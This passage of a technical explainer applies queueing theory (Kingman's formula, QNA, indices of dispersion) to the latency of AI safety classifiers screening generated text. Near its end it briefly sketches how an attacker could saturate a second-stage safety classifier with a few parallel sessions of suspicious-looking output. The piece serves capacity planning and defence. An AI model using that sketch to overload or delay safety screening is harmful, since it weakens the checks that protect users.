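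The idle time is counted once per call, and is zero for a call that finds the server busy.

At 72% utilisation, the mean gap between calls is 50 milliseconds. Poisson gaps have a variance of 50², or 2,500, and constant service times have none. The server is idle when 28% of calls arrive, and has then been idle for 50 milliseconds on average. If the idle time before every other call is counted as zero, the mean idle time per call is 14 milliseconds and its variance is 1,204. The mean wait is the difference between the two variances divided by twice the mean idle time, or (2,500 − 1,204) ÷ 28 = 46 milliseconds, as in the table.

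The derivation adds the two variances, which is correct only if service times don't depend on the gaps. The averaging step also requires a call's wait to be independent of its own service time and of the gap that follows. If short gaps tend to follow short gaps, or slow checks tend to follow slow checks, the true wait can be much longer than the formula gives.

The variance of the idle times depends on the exact pattern of arrivals, which an operator rarely knows. Kingman proved that leaving it out gives an upper bound on the wait. For the stage at 72% utilisation with constant service times, the bound is 2,500 ÷ 28 = 89 milliseconds with Poisson arrivals and 357 milliseconds when A is 4. The approximation instead sets the variance of the idle times to (1 − ρ²) times the variance of the gaps. This is exact for Poisson arrivals, but for other arrival patterns the true wait can be above or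 below the estimate.

As utilisation approaches 1, the server is rarely idle and the missing term shrinks to zero. The percentage errors of both the bound and the approximation then also shrink to zero, for any distributions with finite variances. In this heavy-traffic limit, the mean wait depends only on the means and variances of the gaps and service times.

In the same limit, the distribution of waits becomes exponential. A call's wait has the same distribution as the highest level reached by a random walk that drifts downwards, where each step is a service time minus a gap between arrivals. Near saturation, the steps are tiny compared with that level. A walk that has reached 500 milliseconds therefore has almost the same chance of climbing another 500 as a new walk has of climbing its first 500, so the chance of reaching 1,000 milliseconds is about the square of the chance of reaching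 500. The same reasoning applies at any level, and only an exponential distribution has this property.

About 5% of calls therefore wait more than three times the mean, and 1% wait more than 4.6 times the mean. At 95% utilisation with constant service times, SentGuard's mean wait would be 342 milliseconds under Poisson arrivals, and 1% of calls would wait over 1.6 seconds. If A were 4, the mean wait would be 1.4 seconds, and 1% of calls would wait over 6.3 seconds.

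### A classifier that barely keeps up with its generator

Kingman's formula also applies to a token-level classifier that serves a single stream. The gaps between arrivals are the generator's times per token, and the utilisation is the decision ratio. In the tightest pairing that Kavumba and colleagues measured, the classifier took 9.5 milliseconds per decision and the generator took 9.8 milliseconds per token, a ratio of 0.969. The congestion factor is therefore 0.969 ÷ 0.031 = 31, so even small irregularities make tokens queue.

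Kavumba and colleagues published only average times, so the next table uses assumed values for their variation. The table gives the mean wait once the queue has settled and, under release first, how many more tokens a user would see before the verdict on a given token arrives.

| Variation of both times | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Mean wait | Further tokens shown |
|---|---|---|---|
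| 0.01 | 10% | 3 ms | 1 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 30 ms | 4 |
| 1 | 100% | 300 ms | 31 |

The estimate based on the decision ratio alone gives zero further tokens in all of these cases. The time per token is usually fairly regular on a dedicated chip, so the first two rows are more plausible than the third. On a shared chip, other users' work can interrupt either model and make its time per token more variable.

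Short answers end before the queue settles. It starts empty with each new answer, and the mean wait covers about 85% of the distance to its final value after roughly this many tokens:

(A + V) ÷ (1 − ρ)²

This comes to about 200 tokens if both variations are 0.1 and 2,000 if both are 1. With variations of 1, the last token of a 160-token answer would wait about 105 milliseconds on average, and the last token of a 1,024-token answer about 210, compared with an eventual 300. With variations of 0.1, the last token of the short answer would wait about 22 of the eventual 30 milliseconds. A test on short answers can therefore make a tight pairing look safer than it would be on long ones.

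The smaller, 3-billion-parameter classifier avoids the problem. Its ratio is 0.616 with the same generator, and its mean wait would be under 10 milliseconds even if both variations were 1. With the larger classifier, speeding up the generator by just over 3% would push the ratio above 1.

### How variability passes from stage to stage

In a chain, an operator can measure the variation of the traffic entering the first stage, but also needs a value of A for each later stage. *The Queueing Network Analyzer* (Whitt, 1983) describes QNA, a Bell Laboratories program that estimates these values and then applies a version of Kingman's formula to each stage separately. QNA has one rule for each thing that can happen to a stream.

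**Departures.** When a stream with variation A passes through a single server, the variation of the departing stream is approximately:

(1 − ρ²) × A + ρ² × V

When a server is nearly always busy, calls leave at intervals equal to its service times, so the departures vary as much as the service times do. If the server is nearly always idle, each call leaves shortly after it arrives, and the departures look like the arrivals. Whitt noticed that constant service times smooth a stream less than this rule predicts, so the program treats any V below 0.2 as 0.2.

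**Splitting.** If each call goes to a particular next stage with probability p, independently of the others, the variation of that branch is:

p × A + 1 − p

A small random sample of any stream is therefore close to Poisson.

**Merging.** When streams join, QNA first averages their variations, weighted by their rates, and then moves the result towards 1. For k independent streams with equal rates, the average receives this weight and the value 1 receives the rest:

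1 ÷ (1 + 4 × (1 − ρ)² × (k − 1))

Here ρ is the utilisation of the stage that the merged stream enters. If ten generators each sent a stream with a variation of 4, the merged stream would have an effective variation of 1.8 at a stage with 72% utilisation and 3.8 at a stage with 95%. Merging mixes up the short gaps, but over long periods the combined stream fluctuates as much, relative to its rate, as its parts do. Those slow fluctuations affect a busy stage because its queue takes a long time to clear.

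The three-stage chain from the discussion of Jackson networks shows the effect of the departure rule. Each stage has one server and exponential service times, with means of 10, 36 and 20 milliseconds. Suppose 20 chunks a second arrive with a variation of 4.

| Stage | Utilisation | Variation of arrivals | Mean sojourn time | With Poisson arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 4 | 16 ms | 12.5 ms |
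| Middle (SentGuard) | 72% | 3.88 | 262 ms | 129 ms |
| Last | 40% | 2.39 | 43 ms | 33 ms |
| Whole chain | | | 321 ms | 174 ms |

The first stage's sojourn time rises by less than 4 milliseconds, but its output still has a variation of 0.96 × 4 + 0.04 × 1 = 3.88, so the bursts reach SentGuard almost intact and double its sojourn time. A fast first classifier therefore can't protect a slow second one from bursty traffic, and the first one's short queue is a poor indicator of how bursty the traffic is.

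In the two-classifier cascade, the small classifier takes 12 milliseconds and its output stream has a variation of 3.83. If it escalates one chunk in ten at random, the splitting rule gives the escalated stream a variation of only 0.1 × 3.83 + 0.9 = 1.28. But if suspicious chunks come in clusters, the rule would badly underestimate the variation.

The departure rule also implies that the order of the stages matters. In simulations of two queues, *Arranging Queues in Series* found that the order matters most when one queue's service times vary much more than the other's. Suppose two classifiers both average 36 milliseconds and run at 72% utilisation with Poisson arrivals. One takes a constant time. The other is the uneven example, in which one check in ten takes 180 milliseconds and the rest take 20. By the QNA rules, the total wait is about 154 milliseconds if the constant classifier comes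 first and 194 if the uneven one does. The wait is longer with the uneven classifier first because it releases chunks in bunches, which then queue at the next stage.

### The heavy-traffic bottleneck phenomenon

Suresh and Whitt (1990) exposed a serious flaw in the departure rule in *The heavy-traffic bottleneck phenomenon in open queueing networks*. They simulated nine single-server queues in a row, all with exponential service times. The first eight ran at 60% utilisation and the ninth at 90%. In one version, arrivals to the first queue had a variation of 8, and in the other they came at constant intervals.

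Whitt and You (2020) compare the simulated waits with several approximations in *Appendix to A Robust Queueing Network Analyzer Based on Indices of Dispersion*. The table shows some of the mean waits, in multiples of the average gap between arrivals. The M/M/1 column gives the waits for Poisson arrivals.

| Queue | M/M/1 | Variation 8, simulated | Variation 8, QNA | Constant gaps, simulated | Constant gaps, QNA |
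|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 3.28 | 4.05 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Fourth | 0.90 | 1.72 | 1.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Eighth | 0.90 | 1.41 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Ninth | 8.1 | 30.1 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

By the eighth queue, the waits are fairly close to those for Poisson arrivals, as if the earlier queues had smoothed out the bursts. But the bursts return at the ninth, where the simulated wait is more than three times QNA's estimate, far outside the simulation's margin of error of about 17%. If the ninth queue were a SentGuard server with 36-millisecond checks, the mean wait would be 1.2 seconds instead of the predicted 0.36. Similarly, very regular arrivals still shorten the wait at the ninth queue after passing through eight irregular servers.

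The rule fails because it describes only the gap between one departure and the next. Each exponential server alters those gaps, so QNA's estimate of their variation falls from 8 to about 1.2 after eight queues. But a stable queue can't change how many calls pass through over a long period. If 500 extra calls arrive within a few minutes, about 500 extra calls leave within roughly the same time. A queue at 60% utilisation clears quickly, and its waits depend mainly on the individual gaps. A queue at 90% takes far longer to clear, so its waits depend mainly on slow rises and falls in the arrival rate.

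Whitt had already considered the alternative in 1983, noting that when the next stage is close to saturation, the best estimate of the variation of the departures is that of the arrivals. QNA's rules include a weight for mixing the two estimates, but Whitt set it to zero because tests had not yet shown that mixing them helped.

*Sequential Bottleneck Decomposition* (Dai, Nguyen and Reiman, 1994) builds a method on this idea. To analyse a stage, the method treats every less busy stage as if it took no time, so bursts pass through it. For the ninth queue, this gives a wait of 36.5 with bursty arrivals and 4.05 with constant gaps. Both figures are about 20% off, while QNA's were 71% too low and 59% too high, respectively.

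Whitt and You replaced the single number A with a curve that measures the stream's variability over every length of time. In the bursty case, their method estimated the wait at the ninth queue as between 29.1 and 35.3, depending on a tuning choice. It was less accurate at the third to eighth queues, where it underestimated the waits by about 30% to 50%.

For a screening layer, a simple precaution is to calculate the wait at the busiest stage twice, once with QNA's value of A and once with the variation of the original traffic. In the three-stage chain, the two calculations put SentGuard's sojourn time at 262 and 267 milliseconds, so the choice hardly matters. It would matter in a longer chain, or if moderately busy classifiers came before a nearly saturated one.

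### Stages with several servers

For a stage with several servers, QNA multiplies the exact mean wait for Poisson arrivals and exponential service times by the same variability factor:

mean wait ≈ M/M/c mean wait × (A + V) ÷ 2

At 10 answers a second, seven SentGuard servers have a mean wait of 15.5 milliseconds under the M/M/c model. If A were 4 and V were 1, this would rise to 39 milliseconds. An eighth server would cut it to 12, more than offsetting the burstiness. The same burstiness would add far more to the mean wait for a single server at 72% utilisation, raising it from 93 milliseconds to 231.

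This version is less reliable than the one for a single server. Whitt considers it reasonable at moderate utilisation when both variations are at least 0.9 or both are at most 1.1. If arrivals are bursty but service times are nearly constant, the true wait may be much longer than the estimate. A classifier that reads chunks of similar length and writes a fixed verdict could easily meet these conditions. With seven servers, an A of 4 and constant service times, the formula estimates a wait of 31 milliseconds, which is probably too low.

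Adding servers also changes the stream of calls that reaches the next stage. With many servers, calls that start together can finish in a different order and at irregular intervals, so QNA gives service times less influence on the departing stream as the number of servers grows. The influence of the arrivals is not reduced, so adding servers to an early stage does not smooth a burst.

### Where the approximation is poor

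Kingman's formula overestimates the wait when arrivals are more regular than a Poisson process. QNA corrects this by multiplying the estimate for a single server by a factor that Kraemer and Langenbach-Belz proposed for values of A below 1:

e^(−2 × (1 − ρ) × (1 − A)² ÷ (3 × ρ × (A + V)))

In the nine-queue experiment, the uncorrected formula gives an estimate of 0.45 for the first queue when gaps are constant. The correction factor reduces this to 0.29, which matches the simulation.

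No such correction works for bursty arrivals, because streams with the same A can produce very different waits. Suppose a generator finishes a chunk every 40 milliseconds and, after about one chunk in a hundred, pauses for just over a second before starting the next answer. The mean gap is 50 milliseconds and A is 4, as in the example at 72% utilisation. If every check takes 36 milliseconds, each one finishes before the next chunk arrives and no chunk waits, but the formula predicts a wait of 185 milliseconds. If the chunks came in clumps instead, with most of the gaps close to zero, the wait could be well above that figure. For a moderately busy stage, an operator therefore needs to look at the actual arrival times as well as their variance.

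Splitting and merging streams can cause further errors. *The heavy-traffic bottleneck phenomenon under splitting and superposition* (2004) describes a more general form of the bottleneck phenomenon that neither QNA nor several of its successors explain. A screening layer could do both, since escalation splits a stream and a shared classifier merges several.

QNA can also be inaccurate when the network has loops, as it does if the generator rewrites flagged text and sends it through the chain again. Dai and colleagues tested QNA on a network of three stations in which half the customers leaving the second station returned to the first, and half of those leaving the third returned to the second. Even with Poisson arrivals from outside, QNA's estimates of the total time in the network were off by 32% on average across 20 cases. The estimates ranged from 49% too low, when all service times were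 constant, to 97% too high, when service times varied widely at two of the stations. The method that treats less busy stages as instantaneous had an average error of under 4%. QNA's errors would probably be smaller for a classifier chain, because regeneration normally affects a much smaller share of chunks, but simulation is safer than QNA for a chain that rewrites a lot of text.

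## Checking whether classifier calls arrive as a Poisson process

Erlang's formulas and Jackson's theorem assume Poisson arrivals, and Kingman's formula describes any departure from that assumption with a single number. Large traces now show how requests reach language models, but classifier calls need a separate check because every answer produces a series of them.

### Requests in production

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba Cloud over four months. It measured burstiness by the coefficient of variation of the gaps between requests, which is the square root of the A in Kingman's formula and equals 1 for a Poisson process. The coefficient was often above 1 for general-purpose models. The gaps were closest to a gamma distribution for the largest general-purpose model and a Weibull for the medium one, while an exponential could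 fit the smallest. Traffic to the largest model was bursty on Monday and Tuesday but steady on Thursday and Friday.

Other traffic was much closer to Poisson. Xiang and colleagues found that requests to a role-playing model were not bursty at any point in the day they examined, and that an exponential distribution fitted the gaps between requests to two reasoning models quite well. They suggest that people type role-playing requests into chatbots, whereas the general-purpose traffic probably includes programs that submit requests in batches. Multi-turn conversations also smooth the reasoning traffic. They accounted for about a tenth of the requests to DeepSeek-R1, and their turns were typically around 100 seconds apart.

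A few clients can determine the arrival pattern of the combined traffic. Of the 2,412 clients that used the smallest general-purpose model, 29 sent 90% of the requests. That model's traffic became bursty one Tuesday night, apparently because requests from a single bursty client peaked.

To find out how much this matters for planning, Xiang and colleagues estimated how many copies of a 14-billion-parameter model they would need to serve ten minutes of real traffic with 30,000 requests. They generated two kinds of artificial traffic, measured the highest rate one copy could sustain with each, and then ran the real traffic to check the estimates. The target was for 99% of requests to get their first token within 2.25 seconds, with at most half a second between tokens.

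The usual way to generate traffic is to match the overall statistics of the real requests without distinguishing between clients. An operator who used this method would have bought 12 copies, half of the roughly 24 that the real traffic needed. The ServeGen method, which imitates each client separately, gave an estimate of 25. Traffic from the simpler method varied less in its short-term request rate than the real traffic, and it lacked the link between that rate and the length of the requests. The test compared traffic generators, not classifiers, so the factor of two may not carry over to a screening layer.

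Bursts can also persist. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) released a trace of 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models on a commercial platform, from April 2025 to April 2026. Most models had a coefficient of variation above 1. For many of the bursty ones, successive gaps between requests were positively correlated, so short gaps tended to follow short gaps, whereas Kingman's formula assumes that the gaps are independent.

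The year-long trace also contains signs of automated traffic. About half of repeat requests from the same user to the same model came within 0.1 seconds of the previous one. Many users of one popular model became active at the same times. Nixon and colleagues suggest that these users could be related accounts or coordinated applications. If so, counting users would overstate the number of independent sources.

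In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.48 billion requests on a marketplace for models and found that burstiness differs between types of model. For conventional models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the number of requests per second had a low coefficient of variation but changed sharply from one second to the next. For models with over 100 billion parameters that use only part of their network for each token, it had a high coefficient of variation but changed more gradually.

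Part of this contrast may reflect how many requests each group received. If a Poisson process averages μ arrivals a second, the coefficient of variation of its counts is 1 ÷ √μ and the mean squared change between seconds is 2μ. A busier Poisson stream therefore has a lower coefficient of variation and larger changes. The request rate also affects another of their findings, that the busiest 5% of seconds carried between 9.5% and 18% of an hour's requests. In a Poisson stream, that share would be about 6% at 100 requests a second and about 10% at 5 a second.

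The request counts per millisecond are stronger evidence of clustering. In milliseconds with at least one request, the small models received an average of 2.63 requests. (This average must exclude empty milliseconds, because the whole platform received only about 0.14 requests per millisecond.) Poisson traffic at the platform's full rate would average 1.07 requests per nonempty millisecond, so many requests to small models probably arrived in batches.

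### The index of dispersion

The index of dispersion is the variance of the number of arrivals in a time window divided by the mean. For a Poisson process it is 1 at every rate and window length, so it allows a fair comparison between busy and quiet streams.

An operator can estimate the index of dispersion from a log of classifier calls by cutting an hour into equal windows, counting the calls in each and dividing the variance of the counts by their mean. The operator then repeats this with longer windows. For a Poisson stream, the estimate from n windows typically differs from 1 by about √(2 ÷ n), or 0.07 for the 360 ten-second windows in an hour. A result of 1.5 would therefore be clear evidence against Poisson arrivals. Using a whole day instead of an hour would raise the index simply because traffic is heavier in the afternoon than at night.

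Counting arrivals over long windows can reveal bursts that barely affect the variability of the gaps between arrivals. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (Katageri, Rani and Sengupta, 2026) tests scheduling methods on simulated requests whose rate switches at random between two levels, which in one example are 50 and 120 requests a second. Suppose each level lasts a minute on average (an assumed figure), giving an overall mean of 85 requests a second. The squared coefficient of variation of the gaps is then only 1.4, not far from the Poisson value of 1. But the index of dispersion, which is also 1 for a Poisson process, is about 15 for one-second windows, 130 for ten-second windows and 870 in the long run. Kingman's formula with A = 1.4 would predict waits not much longer than under Poisson arrivals, even though a server that could handle 100 requests a second would be overloaded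 for a minute at a time on average.

### Why classifier calls cluster

The classifier calls that screen answers do not arrive as a Poisson process, even if the answers start as one. In *Wide Area Traffic* (1995), Paxson and Floyd found the same pattern in 24 traces of internet traffic. User-started sessions, such as remote logins, fitted a Poisson process with a fixed rate for each hour, but the packets within the sessions did not.

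For classifier calls, the size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let m be the number of calls per answer. In a long window, the number of answers with exactly m calls has a Poisson distribution, so its variance equals its mean. Each of these answers brings m calls, which multiplies the mean by m and the variance by m². Adding up over all values of m gives:

long-run index of dispersion = E[m²] ÷ E[m]

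E stands for the average over all answers. In the running example every answer has 16 calls, so the index is 256 ÷ 16 = 16.

Variation in answer length raises the index further. Xiang and colleagues found that an exponential distribution fits the length of most models' answers well. The number of fixed-size chunks per answer is then roughly geometric, so an answer has the same chance of ending after each chunk. With a mean of 16 chunks, E[m²] is 496 and the index is 31.

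At 160 calls a second, a stage receives an average of 9,600 calls a minute. If the calls arrived as a Poisson process, the standard deviation of the count per minute would be 98. It is about 390 if every answer has 16 calls, and about 540 if the number of calls per answer follows a geometric distribution with the same mean.

If the requests are bursty too, the effects multiply. When the number of answers has an index of dispersion of J, the long-run index for calls is:

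E[m] × J + variance of m ÷ E[m]

With J = 4 and exactly 16 calls per answer, the index is 64.

Classifier calls can therefore be bursty even when requests are not. Requests to reasoning models arrive as a nearly Poisson process, but Xiang and colleagues found that the models' reasoning can be four times as long as the answer that follows. If the classifier also screens the reasoning, each request produces many more calls. If the number of calls per request followed a geometric distribution with a mean of 80, the index of dispersion would be 159.

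Other trends can lower the index. In the trace that Nixon and colleagues released, the median output fell from a few hundred tokens to under a hundred within a year. Shorter answers produce fewer calls per cluster, although a few very long answers can keep E[m²] high. Larger chunks also reduce the number of calls. With 40-token chunks, the running example needs four calls per answer, and the index falls from 16 to 4.

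### Smooth over milliseconds, bursty over seconds

The long-run index describes windows much longer than an answer. Over shorter windows, the calls look quite different because each answer generates them at regular intervals.

Suppose 20 answers are in progress and each sends a call every 125 milliseconds. As long as the same 20 continue, the classifier receives exactly 20 calls in every 125-millisecond window. In a Poisson process with the same mean, the count would have a standard deviation of about 4.5. The index of dispersion for the regular calls is 0 at this window length and 0.5 for windows half as long.

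Over several seconds, the number of answers in progress changes as some end and others begin. If 28 are in progress instead of 20, the call rate is 40% higher until enough of them finish. The table shows the combined effect when answers start as a Poisson process and the generator begins writing each one immediately.

| Window length | Index with 16 calls per answer | Index with a geometric number, mean 16 |
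|---|---|---|
| Up to 125 ms | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 s | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 s | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 2 s | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| 10 s | 14.9 | 25.0 |
| 1 minute | 15.8 | 30.0 |
| Long run | 16 | 31 |

No answer can send two calls within a window of up to 125 milliseconds, so the calls in such a window form a Poisson process. At this scale, the regularity of each stream exactly offsets the variation in the number of streams. At 160 calls a second, the average gap is only 6 milliseconds, and the gaps follow an exponential distribution almost perfectly. An operator who checked only a histogram of gaps would conclude that Erlang's formulas apply.

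Telephone engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they began to send speech as packets. A speaker's telephone sends packets at regular intervals during speech and few or none during silence. According to *Characterization of arrival statistics of multiplexed voice packets* (1983), engineers could treat the combined packets from many speakers as a Poisson process with reasonable accuracy. The table shows that this approximation holds for short windows.

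The Poisson approximation fails over longer periods. *Traffic Smoothing Effects of Bit Dropping in a Packet Voice Multiplexer* (1988) attributes the high burstiness of combined voice streams to correlations between successive gaps. Sriram and Whitt (1986), in *Characterizing Superposition Arrival Processes in Packet Multiplexers for Voice and Data*, measured these correlations with an index of dispersion for intervals. This is the variance of the total length of k successive gaps, divided by k times the squared mean gap. For k = 1 it equals Kingman's A. In the running example, the correlation between any two gaps is tiny, but hundreds of these correlations add up, so the index rises from about 1 towards 16 as k grows. Sriram and Whitt still gave the QNA program a single variability number for the arrivals, but made that number depend on utilisation.

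Another approach ignores individual packets and treats the data as a fluid. Anick, Mitra and Sondhi (1982), in *Stochastic Theory of a Data-Handling System with Multiple Sources*, modelled independent sources that switch on and off at random and send data at a constant rate while on. The buffer fills only while more sources are on than the output channel can serve. Norros, Roberts and colleagues write in *The Superposition of Variable Bit Rate Sources in an ATM Multiplexer* that this approximation is reasonable when the gaps between arrivals are short compared with the time between rate changes. In the running example, the gaps average 6 milliseconds, and an answer starts or ends every 50 milliseconds on average.

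In a screening layer, a source that is on corresponds to an answer in progress. Each answer in progress keeps 0.288 SentGuard servers busy, so seven servers can keep up with 24 answers at once. If answers start as a Poisson process, the number in progress has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20, however much their lengths vary, and it exceeds 24 for 16% of the time. With 28 in progress, the wait at a seven-server stage grows by about 150 milliseconds every second. An eighth server would cut the share of time over capacity to 5%, and a ninth would cut it to 0.8%.

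### Which window length determines the wait

A brief burst matters little if the server soon catches up. Whitt and You use the index of dispersion to find the window length that matters most for a single server. With s as the mean service time, V as the variation of service times and I(x) as the index for windows of length x, their formula is:

mean backlog ≈ the largest value, over all x, of √(2 × ρ × s × x × (I(x) + V)) − (1 − ρ) × x

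The backlog is the server time needed to finish all the calls present. The first term is √2 times the standard deviation of the work that arrives in a window, and the second is the server's spare time in that window. The difference is largest at an intermediate window length, because little extra work can arrive in a short window and the server has time to catch up in a long one. The factor of √2 makes the formula exact for Poisson arrivals.

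The table applies this to one SentGuard server. Every check takes 36 milliseconds, every answer has 16 calls, and the start times of answers follow a Poisson process. The last two columns convert the backlog into a mean wait.

| Utilisation | Window that matters most | Index for that window | Estimated mean wait | Mean wait if calls were Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 ms | 1 | 18 ms | 18 ms |
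| 72% | 3.3 s | 12.8 | 750 ms | 46 ms |
| 90% | 27 s | 15.6 | 2.8 s | 162 ms |

At high utilisation, the clusters make the wait about sixteen times as long. The formula makes this increase look more sudden than it is, because it uses only the worst window. At 50% utilisation, the true wait would be more than 18 milliseconds, because one server can keep up with only three answers at once and four or more would be in progress about 10% of the time.

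*Performance Analysis of a Statistical Multiplexer Offered Integrated Voice and Data Traffic* (1987) notes that correlations in traffic have particularly strong effects on the tail of the delay distribution, which here means the slowest checks. An operator with a target for the 99th percentile of delay therefore has more reason to measure dispersion than one with a target for the mean.

*Internet Traffic Trends Toward Poisson and Independent as the Load Increases* (2002) reports that packet arrivals become more like a Poisson process as the number of active connections grows, and that counts vary less relative to their mean. The long-run index for classifier calls doesn't fall as traffic grows, because it depends only on the number of calls per answer, but the resulting variation overloads a larger stage less often. With ten times the traffic and 70 servers, the average number of answers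 in progress would be 200, and the servers could keep up with 243. The number in progress would exceed that limit about 0.1% of the time, compared with 16% for the smaller stage at the same utilisation.

This advantage depends on answers starting independently. If 29 clients send most of the requests, or many accounts belong to one application, a large system can fluctuate like a much smaller one.

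### The generator as a limiter

The calculations so far assume that the generator starts every answer as soon as the request arrives, but real generators have limited capacity. *Astrolabe* (Da and Kalyvianaki, 2026) explains that serving software usually processes requests in a batch, up to a maximum size. When one request finishes, the software admits the next in order of arrival. A burst of requests therefore queues before the generator, and the classifier never receives more streams at once than the maximum batch size.

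With 20 slots, the running example can't produce more than 160 calls a second, and six SentGuard servers can check 167. The Erlang formulas gave a mean wait of 134 milliseconds for six servers at this load because they allow the number of calls to vary without limit. If all 20 slots are always busy and every check takes exactly 36 milliseconds, the queue can't build up like this. Even if all 20 calls arrived at once, the last would wait 108 milliseconds. Usually the calls would be spread over the 125-millisecond cycle and wait much less.

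The formula that Anick, Mitra and Sondhi derived for long queues shows how the effect depends on the number of slots. The probability that the backlog exceeds x falls roughly as e^(−r × x), where:

r = (1 − ρ) ÷ ((1 − p) × (1 − k ÷ N))

N is the number of sources, p is the share of time each one is on, and k is the number of sources the output can serve at once. One unit of the backlog x is the work from an average answer, which is 0.576 seconds of server time here. The formula assumes that on and off periods have exponentially distributed lengths, which fits the answer lengths in the traces.

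The next table is for seven servers and an average of 20 answers in progress. With seven servers, k is 24.3. The last column shows how much longer a wait must be to be ten times rarer.

| Generator slots | Share of time each slot is writing | Extra wait for a tenfold fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | not applicable | 1,070 ms |
| 40 | 50% | 210 ms |
| 30 | 67% | 68 ms |
| 25 | 80% | 6 ms |

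With 40 slots, if 1% of calls waited longer than half a second, 0.1% would wait longer than about 0.7 seconds. With 24 slots or fewer, the servers can always keep up, apart from brief queues when calls coincide. The M/M/c model gives a wait of 67 milliseconds for seven servers, which is far too low for a generator with plenty of spare slots and too high for one that is nearly always full.

Limiting the call rate moves the user's wait to before the first token, where a faster classifier can't shorten it.

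The limit also means that the operator should choose the number of servers for a full generator rather than for average traffic. Suppose the generator has 20 slots but averages 12 answers in progress. The classifier's average offered load is then 3.46 erlangs, which would keep five servers 69% busy. During a long burst of requests, all 20 slots stay full and the load rises to 5.76 erlangs, more than five servers can handle. After five minutes, calls would be waiting about 46 seconds, a delay that a sixth server would prevent.

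The limit on classifier calls can change. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the number of running copies of a popular model followed the volume of tokens. An operator that adds generator copies during a burst also raises the limit, so it has to expand the classifier stage at the same time. The same applies if several generators share one classifier, because the limit is then the sum of their slots.

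### Clustered escalations

A generator's slots limit the number of chunks but not the share that the first classifier escalates, so the second stage of a cascade can receive a burst even when total traffic is steady.

Take a larger version of the running example with 110 answers a second, or 1,760 chunks. If the first stage escalates 5.5% of them, SentGuard receives about 97 calls a second, and five servers run at 70% utilisation. They saturate when the escalation rate reaches:

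5.5% ÷ 0.70 = 7.9%

An increase of 2.4 percentage points would hardly show on a graph of total traffic.

How likely this is depends on how escalations cluster. If each chunk has the same independent chance of escalation, the splitting formula that Whitt and You use gives an index of dispersion for the escalated calls of:

0.055 × 16 + 0.945 = 1.8

In ten seconds, the second stage would receive 968 calls on average and could handle 1,389. The difference is about ten standard deviations, so random variation would almost never overload the stage for that long. But suspicious chunks probably cluster in the same answers. If the first stage escalates either all 16 chunks of an answer or none, the index stays close to 16, and the difference is only 3.5 standard deviations. The second stage would then be overloaded in a little under one in a thousand ten-second windows, and each overload would be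 small and brief.

A change in one customer's behaviour is more dangerous. The 29 largest clients in the ServeGen example each sent 3.1% of the requests on average. If a client of that size began sending only text that looks suspicious, perhaps because it moderates content for another company, the overall escalation rate would rise from 5.5% to 8.4%. The second stage would then fall steadily behind, and after one minute its calls would wait about four seconds.

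An attacker could saturate the second stage with even less traffic. If every chunk of the attacker's answers goes to that stage, and the classifier doesn't stop those answers early, 2.6 extra answers a second are enough, on a service that delivers 110 a second to everyone else. Each answer takes two seconds to write, so a script could do this with about six parallel sessions. Sizing the second stage for 50% utilisation would take seven servers instead of five and raise the escalation rate it can handle to 11%, but an attacker could still saturate it with about 13 sessions.

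## Checking whether service times are independent

Jackson's theorem assumes that each service time is drawn independently of the chunk's service time at the previous stage, the service times of neighbouring chunks, and how busy the stage is. None of these assumptions holds for classifiers that read text. The resulting errors can go in either direction, and an operator can't detect them from average service times.

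### The same text at every stage

A chunk that is slow for one classifier, perhaps because it follows a lot of earlier text, is often slow for the next one too. Leonard Kleinrock met this problem in the 1960s when he modelled communication networks that pass messages from node to node. A message keeps its length, so one that takes long to send over the first line also takes long over the second. To use Jackson's results, Kleinrock assumed that every message gets a new, independently drawn length at each node. This independence assumption works well when traffic from many routes mixes at each node, because a message usually has different neighbours in each queue. In a chain of classifiers, all chunks take the same route in the same order, so this mixing does not occur.

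Boxma (1979), in *On a tandem queueing model with identical service times at both counters*, solved the extreme case, in which each customer needs exactly the same time at two single-server queues. A short calculation shows why the result differs from Jackson's. Suppose the first stage has a backlog and the second starts out empty. Each chunk then reaches the second stage one service time, T, after the chunk before it. If that previous chunk spends a total time R at the second stage, it still has R − T to go when the new one arrives, so:

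sojourn time at the second stage = max(R − T, 0) + T = max(R, T)

Every chunk therefore spends as long at the second stage as the longest service time so far in that busy spell. This maximum grows slowly. Among 1,000 exponential service times, the longest is on average only 7.5 times the mean, whereas the wait in an ordinary queue grows without limit as utilisation approaches 1. In the second part of the study, Boxma compared the second queue with one that receives the same Poisson traffic directly. In heavy traffic, the first queue significantly reduced the mean and variance of the time spent at the second.

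At low utilisation, dependence makes the wait longer. When a chunk is slow at the first stage, the next chunk catches up with it, then waits behind it again at the second stage because the first chunk is slow there too.

*A Comparison Between Tandem Queues with Dependent and Independent Service Times* (Pinedo and Wolff, 1982) studies both effects for exponential service times. Sandmann's *Performance Evaluation of Dependent Two-Stage Services* simulates the same case and finds that the two effects cancel out when utilisation is about 58%. The table scales Sandmann's results to two classifiers that each take 36 milliseconds on average, as SentGuard does.

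| Utilisation of both stages | Mean wait at second stage, independent times | Mean wait, identical times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 ms | 7 ms |
| 50% | 36 ms | 41 ms |
| 60% | 54 ms | 53 ms |
| 80% | 144 ms | 91 ms |
| 90% | 324 ms | 130 ms |
| 95% | 684 ms | 170 ms |

For two equally fast stages, Jackson's theorem underestimates waits when they are short and overestimates them when they are long. Plans for heavy load that rely on it are therefore conservative.

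That changes if the second classifier is slower than the first. Sandmann also ran cases where each customer's second service took exactly half or twice as long as the first. The next table gives the mean wait at the second stage as a multiple of the wait with independent service times.

| Utilisation of the busier stage | Second stage twice as fast | Equal | Second stage twice as slow |
|---|---|---|---|
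| 10% | 1.90 | 1.64 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.22 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.40 | 1.04 |

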